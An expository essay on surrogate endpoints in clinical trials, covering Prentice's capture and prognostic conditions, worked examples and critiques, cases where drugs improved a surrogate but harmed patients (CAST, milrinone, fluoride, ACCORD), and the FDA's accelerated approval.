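Extra heartbeats after a heart attack would have met the definitions in all three papers, since they predicted sudden death and there was a biological reason to suppress them. None of the definitions, as worded, requires evidence of a treatment's effect on the true outcome. Wittes and colleagues came closest, warning that a new treatment might lower a risk factor through a mechanism unrelated to the disease.

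### The definition and its two conditions

Researchers use a surrogate to learn about a treatment's effect, and Prentice based his definition on that purpose. A trial usually tests a null hypothesis, the assumption that the treatment makes no difference. By his definition, a measure is a surrogate if a test of the null hypothesis for that measure is also a valid test of the null hypothesis for the true outcome. The two null hypotheses therefore have to be true or false together. If the true outcome is death, for example, a drug must change the death rate whenever it changes the surrogate, and only then.

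Prentice's definition requires a surrogate to show only whether a treatment affects the true outcome. He considered requiring it to show the size of the effect too, but decided that a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply. A drug could therefore have a large effect on a valid surrogate and still save very few lives.

Checking the definition directly would require many trials, so Prentice derived two conditions that researchers could examine in a single set of data. In the notation that later statisticians adopted, Z is the treatment, S is the surrogate and T is the true outcome. P(T | S, Z) is the risk of the true outcome among patients with a given surrogate value and treatment.

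The capture condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Under this condition, once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the patient's risk any better. Its name comes from Prentice's remark that a surrogate should "capture" the relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. In many later papers, "the Prentice criterion" refers to this condition alone.

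The prognostic condition is

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

This means the surrogate has to predict the true outcome to some degree. Every prognostic marker meets this condition, including the stained fingers of the Swiss smokers.

Prentice's own version follows the same reasoning but uses the death rate at each moment of the trial instead of a single risk. In his version, S includes every measurement up to that moment, such as a series of blood-pressure readings.

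### How the conditions link the two tests

The derivation starts from a fact about averages. The risk of death in a treatment group is the average of the risks at each level of the surrogate, weighted by the share of the group at that level:

P(T | Z) = sum over all levels s of P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

Under the capture condition, the risk at each level is the same whichever treatment patients received. Z therefore drops out of the first factor:

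P(T | Z) = sum over all levels s of P(T | S = s) × P(S = s | Z)

The treatment can now change the risk of death only by moving patients from one level of the surrogate to another. If it moves nobody, Z drops out of the second factor too, and the risk is the same in every group. So any treatment that changes the death rate must also change the surrogate.

The inference from the surrogate to the outcome needs the prognostic condition as well. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, give the argument for a surrogate with two levels, such as extra beats present or absent. Subtracting one group's risk from the other's gives a simple product:

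difference in risk between the groups = (risk with extra beats − risk without) × (difference between the groups in the share of patients with extra beats)

The prognostic condition ensures that the first factor isn't zero, so the product is zero only if the second factor is. A treatment that changes the share of patients with extra beats must therefore change the death rate.

When the surrogate has three or more levels, this last step can fail because effects may cancel out. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example with 500 patients in each group and a surrogate with three levels, at which the risks of the true outcome are 20, 50 and 80 percent. In the comparison group, 50 patients are at the low-risk level, 300 at the middle level and 150 at the high-risk level. The treatment moves 100 patients from the middle level to the low-risk level and another 100 from the middle to the high-risk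 level. The surrogate has changed greatly and both conditions hold, but 280 patients in each group have the true outcome.

Prentice had anticipated such cases and added a proviso that the treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out, leaving average risk unchanged. He expected this proviso to be harmless in most trials, but thought that anyone who infers an effect on deaths from an effect on the surrogate should justify the inference using knowledge of how risk varies with the surrogate.

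### A surrogate for some treatments and not others

Because Z appears in the capture condition, a measure can meet the condition for one pair of treatments and fail it for another. Prentice thought that a series of blood-pressure readings might be a surrogate for coronary heart disease in a trial comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the number of cigarettes people smoke might replace lung cancer as the endpoint in a comparison of educational programmes, but it would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in people who go on smoking.

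Even among blood-pressure drugs, the condition fails if one of them affects deaths other than through blood pressure. Two drugs might lower blood pressure equally while one also damages the kidneys. Patients with the same readings would then have different risks of death depending on which drug they took.

Prentice discussed bypass pathways in most detail for cancer. Suppose researchers record whether each patient's tumour has disappeared and use this in place of death. For this to be a valid surrogate, the death rate among patients whose tumours have disappeared must be the same on every treatment in the trial. It won't be if one treatment has fatal side effects, or if the treatments differ in their effects on cancer elsewhere in the body. The death rate must also be the same among patients whose tumours remain, and it won't be if one treatment partly shrinks more of those tumours. Researchers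 could account for partial shrinkage by adding another category to the surrogate, but no measurement of the tumour, however fine, would detect deaths caused by a drug's toxicity.

Choosing the right surrogate can be difficult even without side effects. Prentice's colleagues in Seattle were studying whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could replace death from breast cancer as the endpoint in trials of mammography. They might count a tumour as advanced if it was at least two centimetres across and had spread to some lymph nodes. The definition would have to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis had very little risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that, after diagnosis, women who had been going for screening died at the same rate as women who had not. Widening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

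If researchers could find a suitable definition, Prentice thought it would probably work for other mammography schedules too. Researchers therefore don't have to validate a surrogate from scratch for each new trial, but to extend it to a new treatment they need evidence or theory that the treatment works in the same way.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often any measure would qualify. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the comparison group, but not the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease. He suggested that the benefit of lowering a risk factor may take a long time to appear and may never offset the harm done in earlier years. If so, a man whose blood pressure has just fallen to a healthy level has a higher risk than a man whose pressure was always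 healthy. The capture condition then fails even if the treatment has no harmful side effect.

### A worked example of a direct harmful effect

A drug can improve the surrogate and still increase deaths, as an invented example with round numbers shows. Suppose 6 percent of untreated heart-attack survivors with extra beats die within a year, compared with 2 percent of those without. On placebo, the extra beats disappear in 20 percent of patients. A drug raises this to 90 percent, but it also adds 5 percentage points to every patient's risk of death through a pathway that bypasses the extra beats. With 1,000 patients in each group, the results are as follows.

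| Group | Extra beats | Patients | Risk of death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Present | 800 | 6% | 48 |
| Placebo | Suppressed | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Drug | Present | 100 | 11% | 11 |
| Drug | Suppressed | 900 | 7% | 63 |

On placebo, 52 patients die, or 5.2 percent. A researcher might know the placebo risks and the drug's effect on extra beats but have no data on deaths among patients taking it. That researcher would predict a death rate of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 percent, and the drug would seem to prevent more than half the deaths. In fact, 74 of the 1,000 patients on the drug die, or 7.4 percent.

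The prognostic condition holds in this example. Within each group, patients with extra beats are 4 percentage points more likely to die than patients without. Pooling the two groups shrinks the gap to half a point (6.6 against 6.1 percent). The capture condition fails, because the risk is 5 points higher on the drug whether or not patients have extra beats. A doctor who saw only patients on the drug would notice that those whose extra beats had gone did better than the rest, and might well conclude that the drug was working.

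Suppressing the extra beats does some good in this example. The drug moves 70 percent of patients from a 6 percent risk of death to a 2 percent risk, which lowers the death rate by 2.8 percentage points. The bypass pathway raises it by 5 points, for a net increase of 2.2. If that pathway added exactly 2.8 points, the drug would greatly improve the surrogate and have no effect on deaths. If it added only 1 point, the drug would save lives, though fewer than predicted. The surrogate would still fail the capture condition, but a researcher who approved the drug because it suppressed extra beats would have made the right decision.

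A helpful bypass pathway breaks the condition as well, as in Fleming's example of gamma-interferon, which prevented infections without changing the surrogate.

### Testing the conditions against data

*Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) turned the capture condition into a practical test. Researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the true outcome, adjust it for the surrogate and see whether it falls to zero. But a small study may fail to detect a remaining effect. If the trial in the worked example had 100 patients per group, about five would die on placebo and seven on the drug. A test for a remaining effect would usually find nothing significant, so a dangerous surrogate would pass.

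The same problem arises in real data. Buyse and Molenberghs studied a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. They asked whether losing at least two lines on a reading chart at six months could replace losing at least three lines at one year. The drug was harmful. At one year, 54 percent of patients on it had lost at least three lines, compared with 38 percent on placebo. The six-month figures were almost the same as the one-year figures.

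Early loss of vision strongly predicted later loss. After adjustment for the six-month results, the drug's remaining effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), so the surrogate passed. But the remaining effect was not clearly small. Among patients who had lost fewer than two lines at six months, 9 of 40 on the drug had lost at least three lines by the end of the year, compared with 9 of 65 on placebo. The trial was too small to show whether that difference was due to chance.

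MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, conclude that the criteria can expose a poor surrogate, given enough patients, but can never validate a good one. That is correct about statistical tests, but Prentice wrote that researchers would typically also need biological or mechanistic arguments to defend the capture condition. His criteria specify what such an argument has to establish, which is that the surrogate captures every way the treatment affects the true outcome.

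Later statisticians often use a longer list of criteria, which also requires the treatment to have a statistically significant effect on both the surrogate and the true outcome. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, applied it to five datasets on eye disease, cancer and schizophrenia. Four of the five failed to meet the criteria because at least one of these effects was not significant.

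Such a failure is weak evidence about the surrogate. One of the four was a trial that compared a single daily dose of a schizophrenia drug with the same amount split into two doses, and the researchers hoped to find no difference. Prentice's own two conditions do not include the significance requirements, but a trial in which the treatment barely affects the true outcome is still a weak test, because there is little effect for the surrogate to capture.

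### The surrogate is not randomized

The capture condition requires comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value. This comparison is risky because, although a trial assigns the treatment by chance, patients' surrogate values depend partly on how ill they are. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) shows that the condition can fail even when the treatment has no direct effect on the true outcome, if some unmeasured factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome.

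Scarring of the heart could be such a factor. Suppose half the patients have small scars and a 2 percent risk of death, the other half have large scars and a 6 percent risk, and extra beats don't affect anyone's survival. On placebo, the beats go away in 20 percent of patients, all of whom have small scars. A harmless drug suppresses the beats in 90 percent, including everyone with small scars and most people with large ones. The death rate is 4 percent on both placebo and the drug. But among patients whose beats have gone, it is 2 percent on placebo and about 3.8 percent on the drug, because many of those on the drug have large scars.

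A researcher who saw those figures would be right to reject extra beats as a surrogate but wrong to conclude that the drug was poisonous. A hidden factor could also mask a real direct effect and let a bad surrogate pass. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* proves that the capture condition holds if the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome and no unmeasured factor links either the treatment or the surrogate to the outcome. Randomization rules out such a factor only for the treatment.

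This does not affect Prentice's derivation, which is about probabilities and does not assume that the surrogate causes the outcome. If the capture condition holds, for whatever reason, the two null hypotheses are linked as he described. MacCormick and colleagues also note that a surrogate does not have to lie on the causal path between treatment and outcome. But the result of a check is hard to interpret, because neither passing nor failing proves whether a bypass pathway exists.

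### Measures with more than two values

Buyse and Molenberghs proved that the criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition when the surrogate and the true outcome each have only two values, such as yes or no. For other measures they are not always equivalent, as an example with three levels of risk shows. Prentice's proviso excludes this example, so it does not refute him, but researchers who check only the two conditions could miss the problem.

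Molenberghs and colleagues describe how, with continuous measures such as blood pressure, a surrogate can predict each patient's outcome perfectly and still fail the capture condition. Suppose patients on placebo average 100 on both a blood test and a disability score, and a drug lowers both averages to 90. Within each group, each point above average on the blood test always comes with two points above average on the disability score. A doctor who knows a patient's treatment and blood test result can work out the disability score exactly. But a patient with a blood test result of 100 has a disability score of 100 on placebo and 110 on the drug, so the treatment still matters once the surrogate is known.

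The blood test in this example correctly shows that the drug works and by how much, so rejecting it would be a mistake. Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004) argue in *Prentice’s Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* that Prentice's definition holds for normally distributed measures (those that follow a bell curve) only if the surrogate and the outcome are perfectly correlated within each treatment group. Hardly any pair of medical measures could meet that standard.

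### Begg and Leung's attack, and Berger's

The sharpest dispute began in 1996, when Day and Duffy proposed that a trial of breast cancer screening compare different schedules by the features of the tumours they found, such as size, instead of waiting for deaths. Assuming that the capture condition held, they calculated that the trial would be much shorter and would provide nearly three times as much information about the effect on deaths as a trial that counted deaths.

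It seems absurd that a surrogate could be more informative than the true outcome it replaces. Begg and Leung (2000), in *On the Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Trials (with Discussion)*, accepted that the calculation behind this result was technically correct, but thought the strategy was flawed and that "the fundamental problem is the Prentice criterion itself". They found a related oddity in their own model, where the predicted effect became less precise as the surrogate became more closely correlated with the true outcome.

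Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis defended the criterion in *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points* (2005). They pointed out that Day and Duffy had assumed the capture condition when they estimated the effect from tumours but not when they estimated it from deaths. An assumption adds information, so the comparison was unfair. If both estimates use the assumption, or neither does, and the earlier data come from a trial of the same size, the estimate from tumours loses its advantage. Baker and colleagues traced Begg and Leung's version of the paradox to treating the relationship between surrogate and outcome as known exactly, when researchers have to estimate it from earlier patients.

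Baker and colleagues' explanation removes the paradox, but it also shows how much the estimate depends on the capture condition. If the condition is true, screening affects deaths only through the tumours it finds, and whether a woman with a given tumour then dies is random noise in the comparison. Ignoring that noise makes the estimate more precise. If the condition is false, some of that supposed noise is the treatment's direct effect. In the worked example, a very large study of extra beats could have estimated the predicted death rate of 2.4 percent very precisely, but the prediction would still have been wrong.

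Baker and colleagues also argue that researchers don't need the criterion to estimate the size of a treatment's effect, because Prentice designed it for testing whether there is an effect at all. To estimate the size, they need to know the risk of the true outcome at each level of the surrogate under each treatment, and those risks may differ between treatments. Someone who knew from earlier patients that the risks of death on the drug were 11 and 7 percent could have predicted the actual death rate of 7.4 percent from the extra beats alone.

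Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, objected that people drew the wrong inference from the capture condition. On its own, the condition guarantees that a treatment which affects the true outcome also affects the surrogate. Many people wrongly believed it guaranteed the reverse, that a treatment which affects the surrogate also affects the true outcome. Berger's point agrees with Prentice's derivation, in which this second inference also needs the prognostic condition and the proviso about cancelling effects. But it is a fair criticism of how people used the criterion, because a company that reports an improved surrogate wants regulators to draw the second inference.

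In a 2000 reply to Begg and Leung, which Alonso and colleagues quote, Prentice said he had wanted to show that an early surrogate gives direct information about a later outcome "only in very special circumstances", not to encourage anyone to adopt the criteria in a particular trial. Read this way, the criteria are mainly a warning, and objections that they are hard to satisfy support his point. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, which gives guidance for people planning trials, likewise describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

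### The need for data on the true outcome

To check the capture condition, researchers must compare death rates between treatments among patients with the same surrogate value. This requires a trial that records both the surrogate and the deaths, which Baker and colleagues call a validation trial. The surrogate can save time only in later trials, which record it alone. Buyse and Molenberghs noted that researchers who have measured a treatment's effect on the true outcome precisely enough to check a surrogate well no longer need a surrogate for that treatment.

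The prognostic condition is easier to check, because studies of untreated patients can show whether a marker predicts death. Before CAST, cardiologists had such studies for extra heartbeats but lacked adequate data on deaths among patients taking the new drugs. Nobody can check either condition when the true outcome has never occurred, as with the most serious harms from AI.

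## Other surrogates that failed since 1990, and how often surrogates hold

By the mid-1990s several more drugs had improved a surrogate without helping patients. Fleming and a fellow statistician, David DeMets, sorted such failures by cause in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), using diagrams in which arrows run from a disease to its true outcome. In the best case, the only route passes through the surrogate and the treatment acts before that point, so the surrogate reflects everything the treatment does to the outcome. They drew four ways this can go wrong.

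### Markers that are off the causal path

A disease may produce a marker and a true outcome separately, without either causing the other. Treating the marker then does nothing for the outcome, as with the smokers' stained fingers. In the talk that the Institute of Medicine recorded, Fleming gave the CD4 count of pregnant women with HIV as an example. He put PSA in the same group. Doctors use this blood protein to detect prostate cancer, but it need not play any part in how the cancer kills.

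A trial in patients with kidney failure shows how misleading such a correlation can be. These patients often have a low haematocrit, the share of the blood's volume that red cells take up. The drug Epogen stimulates the body to make red cells, and standard doses raise the haematocrit partway to normal. Researchers compared the standard dose with a dose high enough to raise it to normal. Within each group, patients whose haematocrit was 10 points higher had about a 30 percent lower risk of death. The high dose raised the haematocrit by nearly 10 points on average, so Fleming reckoned it should have cut deaths by at least 25 percent, but the death rate was 30 percent higher than with the standard dose.

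The excess could have been chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for death or a non-fatal heart attack ran from 0.9 to 1.9 times the risk on the standard dose. But the expected benefit lay outside that range. Fleming blamed blood clots, a side effect unrelated to the haematocrit. Clots could explain extra deaths, but if they explained the whole result, they must also have cancelled a large benefit. It seems simpler to suppose that much of the expected benefit never existed, because sicker patients tend to have lower haematocrits and would have died sooner anyway.

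### Drugs that act on one path among several

A surrogate can cause the true outcome and still mislead if the disease also does damage by other routes that the drug doesn't affect. Suppose patients with a healthy level of some marker have a risk of death 10 percentage points lower than other patients, but only 2 of those points are due to the marker. The other 8 are due to damage that usually accompanies an unhealthy level. A drug that corrects only the marker will then save 2 lives per 100 patients, when a doctor might have expected 10.

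This may be what happened with zidovudine (AZT), the first drug for HIV, which blocks an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself. In an early placebo-controlled trial, it reduced deaths among people with advanced disease over an average of four months, and doctors hoped that starting treatment sooner would delay the disease. HIV destroys CD4 cells, and people with low counts are the most likely to develop AIDS, so the CD4 count seemed a natural surrogate.

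*Concorde* (1994) reports a trial of 1,749 people in Britain, Ireland and France who had HIV but no symptoms. Investigators assigned 877 of them to start zidovudine immediately and 872 to take a placebo and start zidovudine if they became ill. After the trial's first year, doctors could also start the drug if a patient's CD4 count stayed low. Three months into treatment, the median count had risen by 20 cells per microlitre of blood in the immediate group and fallen by 9 in the deferred group. This 29-cell difference lasted for up to three years and could not plausibly be explained by chance.

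Patients did not live longer as a result. Estimated three-year survival was 92 percent with immediate treatment and 94 percent with deferred treatment (p = 0.13). In both groups, 18 percent had developed AIDS or died. The trial recorded 347 cases of AIDS or death, more than all other published trials in early infection combined, so it was large enough to detect a useful benefit. American investigators later found that zidovudine slowed the fall in CD4 cells in symptom-free people with counts of 500 or more but did not significantly prolong survival.

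There are other possible explanations. *Concorde* compared immediate with deferred treatment, and 418 people in the deferred group took zidovudine at some point. That would have narrowed any difference in survival, although before they fell ill the deferred group spent 16 percent of the time on the drug, compared with 81 percent in the immediate group. A gain of 29 cells may also have been too small to matter. *Concorde* also found signs of an early clinical benefit that faded, while the difference in CD4 counts persisted. Whatever the reason, anyone relying on the count would have thought treatment was still helping after any benefit had gone.

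DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* describes a trial in which the drug with the better CD4 counts may have been the worse drug. Investigators randomized 467 people who could not tolerate zidovudine to ddI or ddC. After two months, the CD4 count was about 20 cells higher on ddI. But 100 patients on ddI died, compared with 88 on ddC, in groups of nearly equal size (p = 0.07). The difference in deaths could be due to chance, but the higher CD4 count on ddI was not a good reason to expect it to save more lives.

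### Benefits that the surrogate missed

A drug can also help patients through a mechanism that does not involve the surrogate, or through changes too small for the surrogate to register. The standard example is the trial of gamma-interferon in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disease in which the white blood cells that swallow microbes produce too little superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen that helps kill the microbes. Researchers had good reason to expect the drug to work on that defect. Laboratory studies had suggested it would, and Ezekowitz, Dinauer and colleagues, in *Partial Correction of the Phagocyte Defect*, had tested it in patients with the most common form of the disease.

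*A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991) gives the full results for 128 patients with a median age of 15. During follow-up of up to a year, 14 of the 63 patients on the drug had a serious infection, compared with 30 of the 65 on placebo. Including repeat infections, the drug group had 20 serious infections and the placebo group had 56. Superoxide production did not change significantly.

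Nobody knew how the drug worked. Fleming suggested that it might have increased bacterial killing by an amount too small to detect, or helped cells take up antibiotics. The drug worked whether or not patients were taking preventive antibiotics, which is weak evidence against the second idea. The treatment was good even though the argument about its mechanism was wrong, or at least incomplete.

In a diabetes trial, the surrogate was wrong only at first. Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, causing bulges called microaneurysms that doctors can see and count long before a patient loses any sight. The trial compared tight control of blood sugar with ordinary control in 1,441 people for an average of six years. At first, according to DeMets, the microaneurysms tended to be worse with tight control. With longer follow-up, tight control clearly reduced visual impairment and the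 need for laser surgery. If the investigators had stopped early because of the surrogate, they might have abandoned a treatment that protects people's sight.

### Harm by a separate route

In the remaining diagram, the drug affects the true outcome independently of the disease process. Fleming placed encainide and flecainide in this category, along with several drugs for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to supply the body.

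One of these was milrinone, which makes the heart contract more strongly by raising the level of a signalling molecule, cyclic AMP, inside its cells. In an early twelve-week trial of 230 patients, milrinone lengthened the time they could walk on a treadmill by 82 seconds, and heart failure worsened in 34 percent of patients on the drug compared with 47 percent on placebo. But ventricular arrhythmias increased.

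Investigators then randomized 1,088 patients with severe heart failure to milrinone or placebo, on top of their usual drugs, in a trial called PROMISE. They had designed it to detect a 25 percent reduction in deaths, but stopped it five months early, when 30 percent of patients on milrinone had died (168 of 561), compared with 24 percent on placebo (127 of 527). *Effect of oral milrinone on mortality in severe chronic heart failure* (1991) reports a 28 percent increase in mortality (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 61 percent). This is weaker evidence of harm than CAST produced, but patients on milrinone were also hospitalized and fainted more often, and no subgroup lived longer on the drug. Among the sickest patients, mortality increased by 53 percent.

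The PROMISE investigators called the mechanism unknown. The arrhythmias in the earlier trial are an obvious possible cause, but the evidence doesn't confirm it. Milrinone also shows that the choice of true outcome matters. Walking further on a treadmill is close to something patients care about for its own sake, and some might accept a shorter life in exchange for an easier one, but improvement on the treadmill did not predict better survival.

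Researchers drew the wrong conclusion about a similar drug, vesnarinone, even though they counted deaths. DeMets describes an early trial in which a daily dose of 120 milligrams improved exercise and symptoms, but 16 patients on it died, compared with 6 on placebo. The investigators stopped that dose and continued with 60 milligrams, which improved neither. Yet only 13 of the 239 patients on the lower dose died, compared with 33 of 238 on placebo, so the drug seemed to have another benefit that the surrogate had missed. In a later trial with 3,833 patients, about 23 percent died on 60 milligrams, compared with 19 percent on placebo. The earlier, promising result rested on only 46 deaths, and replacing a surrogate with the true outcome does not help much if the trial records too few events.

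The problem with fluoride was different, because the surrogate, bone density, measured how much bone patients had but not how strong it was. Fluoride stimulates bone formation, and doctors had used it against osteoporosis for decades. DeMets describes a trial in which 202 postmenopausal women who already had spinal fractures took calcium with either fluoride or placebo for four years. Fluoride raised bone density by 35 percent in the spine and 12 percent in the neck of the thigh bone. But the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also had three times as many fractures elsewhere, 72 compared with 24.

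The investigators concluded that the new bone was probably weaker, and that fluoride had made the skeleton more fragile. Density had also fallen by 4 percent in the compact bone of the forearm shaft, a loss that a scan of the spine alone would have missed. Only 135 of the women completed the trial, so the exact figures are uncertain. But *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) combined several trials and also found that fluoride raised the density of the spine without preventing spinal fractures, and that higher doses caused more fractures elsewhere.

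The last case involves a treatment target rather than a single drug. Type 2 diabetes raises blood sugar, and the standard measure is haemoglobin A1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months. People with a higher percentage have more heart attacks and strokes. The ACCORD trial, which reported in 2008, randomized 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to intensive treatment, with a target below 6 percent, or standard treatment, with a target between 7 and 7.9 percent. Doctors could use any approved drugs to reach the target. The intensive group reached about 6.4 percent and the standard group about 7.5 percent. After an average of three and a half years, 257 people had died under intensive treatment and 203 under standard treatment, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (95 percent confidence interval 1.01 to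 1.46), and the investigators ended the intensive treatment.

Because patients in ACCORD took many combinations of drugs, it is hard to say what caused the deaths. The intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks, so lower blood sugar may have brought some of the benefit doctors expected, while something else did greater harm. Fleming concluded that with some surrogates "more isn't always better". A modest improvement in the surrogate may help patients, but a larger one may require so much treatment that the side effects outweigh the benefit.

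Individual diabetes drugs have failed too. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* recounts that American and European regulators approved rosiglitazone in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood sugar in short trials. About ten years later, a trial of 4,447 patients found no cardiovascular benefit and more hospital admissions for heart failure. Combined results from other trials suggested that the drug might also cause heart attacks. In 2010 European regulators suspended its sale and the FDA restricted it.

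### Assigning a failure to a diagram

The diagrams are more useful as a list of questions to ask about a new surrogate than as explanations, because several of the cases fit more than one diagram. Fluoride may have harmed bone by a separate route, or it may have improved bone mass without changing the other determinants of strength. In the patients with kidney failure, the marker may have been off the causal path, and the treatment may also have had a harmful side effect.

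Trial results often cannot settle such questions. Fleming pointed out that a trial measures only a drug's net effect. If a diabetes drug prevented exactly as many heart attacks as its effect on blood sugar predicted, it might have worked only through blood sugar, or it might also have had an extra benefit and an extra harm that cancelled out. The trial results would be the same either way, but a second drug with only the extra benefit or only the extra harm would have a different result.

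*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which is about cancer trials, is even more sceptical of biological explanations for failed surrogates. When a drug shrinks tumours but does not prolong life, doctors often suggest that it works better on the original tumour than on cancer that has spread. That may be true, but the data cannot prove it, and more general explanations would also fit. The drug may affect survival directly, or some unmeasured factor may influence both the tumour and survival. Doctors may also change a patient's treatment when the surrogate gets worse, which alters the later outcome.

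Fleming put more weight on biology. He said people had generally thought, decades earlier, that better statistics would solve the problem of validating surrogates. Experience had instead shown the need to better understand diseases and how treatments work. He also thought, though, that completely understanding a complex chronic disease was almost impossible, so combining many trials was the best available guide.

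### How often surrogates hold

These cases are all well known because the surrogate failed. People rarely cite successes, such as a blood-pressure drug that prevented strokes, as lessons about surrogates, so a list of famous failures cannot show how common failure is. Measuring that requires choosing a group of trials, surrogates or drugs without regard to the results, then counting how often the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on patients' health. Researchers have done this in several ways, and their results are not directly comparable.

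Ciani and colleagues (2013) compared 84 randomized trials whose main outcome was a surrogate with 101 whose main outcome mattered directly to patients. They used odds ratios, which divide the odds of an event with treatment by the odds without it. The odds are the share of patients who have the event divided by the share who do not. After adjustment for other differences between the trials, treatments looked better in the surrogate trials by a factor of 1.46 (95 percent confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). For example, if treatment halved the odds of a bad result in surrogate trials, it would be expected to cut the odds by about 27 percent in similar trials of outcomes that matter directly to patients.

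*Surrogate endpoints in trials* says this overestimates the health benefits by more than 40 percent. That wording is too strong if it suggests that the surrogates were wrong, because the two sets of trials tested different treatments. Even a perfect surrogate might respond more strongly than the outcome it predicts. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, note that how patients feel, function or survive often depends on many factors, which dilutes the effect of any one treatment. The safer conclusion is that the size of an effect on a surrogate is a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

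A 2016 law required the FDA to publish a list of the surrogates it accepts. Wallach and colleagues (2024) looked at 37 of these surrogates, all for chronic diseases other than cancer, and searched for meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many trials) linking treatments' effects on the surrogate to their effects on patients. According to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), Wallach and colleagues found none for 22 of the 37. Only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong associations.

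So about 8 percent of the surrogates had strong published support of this kind. The other 92 percent may still be valid. For 22 of them the evidence was missing rather than negative, and in a rare disease there may never be enough trials to combine. But regulators had accepted most of these surrogates without the evidence needed to reveal a misleading one.

There is more data for cancer, because many trials record both a surrogate and survival. The usual surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. *Surrogate endpoints* (McIntyre, 2024) cites a 2020 meta-analysis of solid tumours in which only 38 percent of gains in progression-free survival came with a gain in overall survival. The relationship varies widely between cancers. The Institute for Progress says progression-free survival predicts overall survival very well in advanced colorectal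 cancer and poorly in breast cancer, and McIntyre reports a close relationship in some leukaemias.

The breast cancer drug everolimus is a typical disappointment. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* reports that it delayed progression by 6.5 months in a large trial but did not demonstrably prolong life. One possible reason is that progression is much easier to miscount than survival. If frailer patients stop taking a drug because of its side effects and researchers then stop counting them, the patients who remain will tend to do well, and the drug will seem to delay the disease longer than it does.

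A good response to treatment usually still predicts a better outcome for the individual patient. But McIntyre notes that 25 to 30 percent of breast cancer patients whose tumours disappear completely on treatment eventually relapse and die. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually track outcomes among individual patients, but more rarely track treatment effects across trials. This happened with extra heartbeats and haematocrit, which correctly identified the patients at higher risk but were misleading about whether the treatment helped.

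None of these counts measures how often a drug that improves a surrogate increases deaths. Some drugs have certainly done so since CAST. McIntyre mentions the PI3K inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs that proved more toxic than early trials had suggested, and a multiple myeloma trial in which venetoclax delayed progression but more patients died. Venetoclax is still used for a form of leukaemia, where the balance of benefit and risk is better. Drugs that bring no benefit are probably much more common than drugs that do serious harm, but only a large trial can tell a small increase in deaths from no effect, and most drugs with satisfactory surrogate results are never tested in one.

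### Accelerated approval

Regulators have to make decisions while the evidence is incomplete. To allow for this, the FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, at the height of the AIDS epidemic. A company can sell a drug for a serious condition that lacks good treatments if the drug affects a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Meanwhile, further trials check the benefit. If they succeed, the drug receives regular approval, and if they fail, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

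HIV is the best argument for the policy. Patients were dying within a few years, and a trial that waited to count deaths would have come too late for many of them. From late 1995 the FDA used accelerated approval for the first protease inhibitors, which block a different viral enzyme than zidovudine does, based on CD4 counts and the amount of virus in the blood. Combined with older drugs, they were very effective, and AIDS deaths in the United States fell by more than 40 percent between 1996 and 1997. CD4 counts had misled doctors about giving zidovudine early, but patients did live longer when drugs had much larger effects on the virus. Fleming thought that keeping the virus undetectable for a year was probably a reliable surrogate in patients with very low CD4 counts. He was less sure about people who had only recently caught HIV, for whom a surrogate would shorten trials much more.

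Speed also affects which drugs companies try to develop. A patent runs from about the time of discovery, so each extra year of trials leaves the company one year less to sell without competition. The Institute for Progress, which argues for faster trials, cites a 2015 study of this effect. In blood cancers, where the FDA relied on surrogates for 92 percent of approvals, private investment in research was 112 percent higher than in solid tumours, where the share was 53 percent. The study estimated that getting a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent. This is evidence that companies respond to surrogates, but not that the resulting drugs help patients, because a weak surrogate would attract investment just as well.

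Without surrogate endpoints, people with slow diseases may have to wait a long time for any drug. McIntyre gives the example of a liver disease in which fat and inflammation lead to scarring. It could take ten years or more to learn whether reversing the scarring prevents liver failure, and people who are already ill cannot reasonably wait that long.

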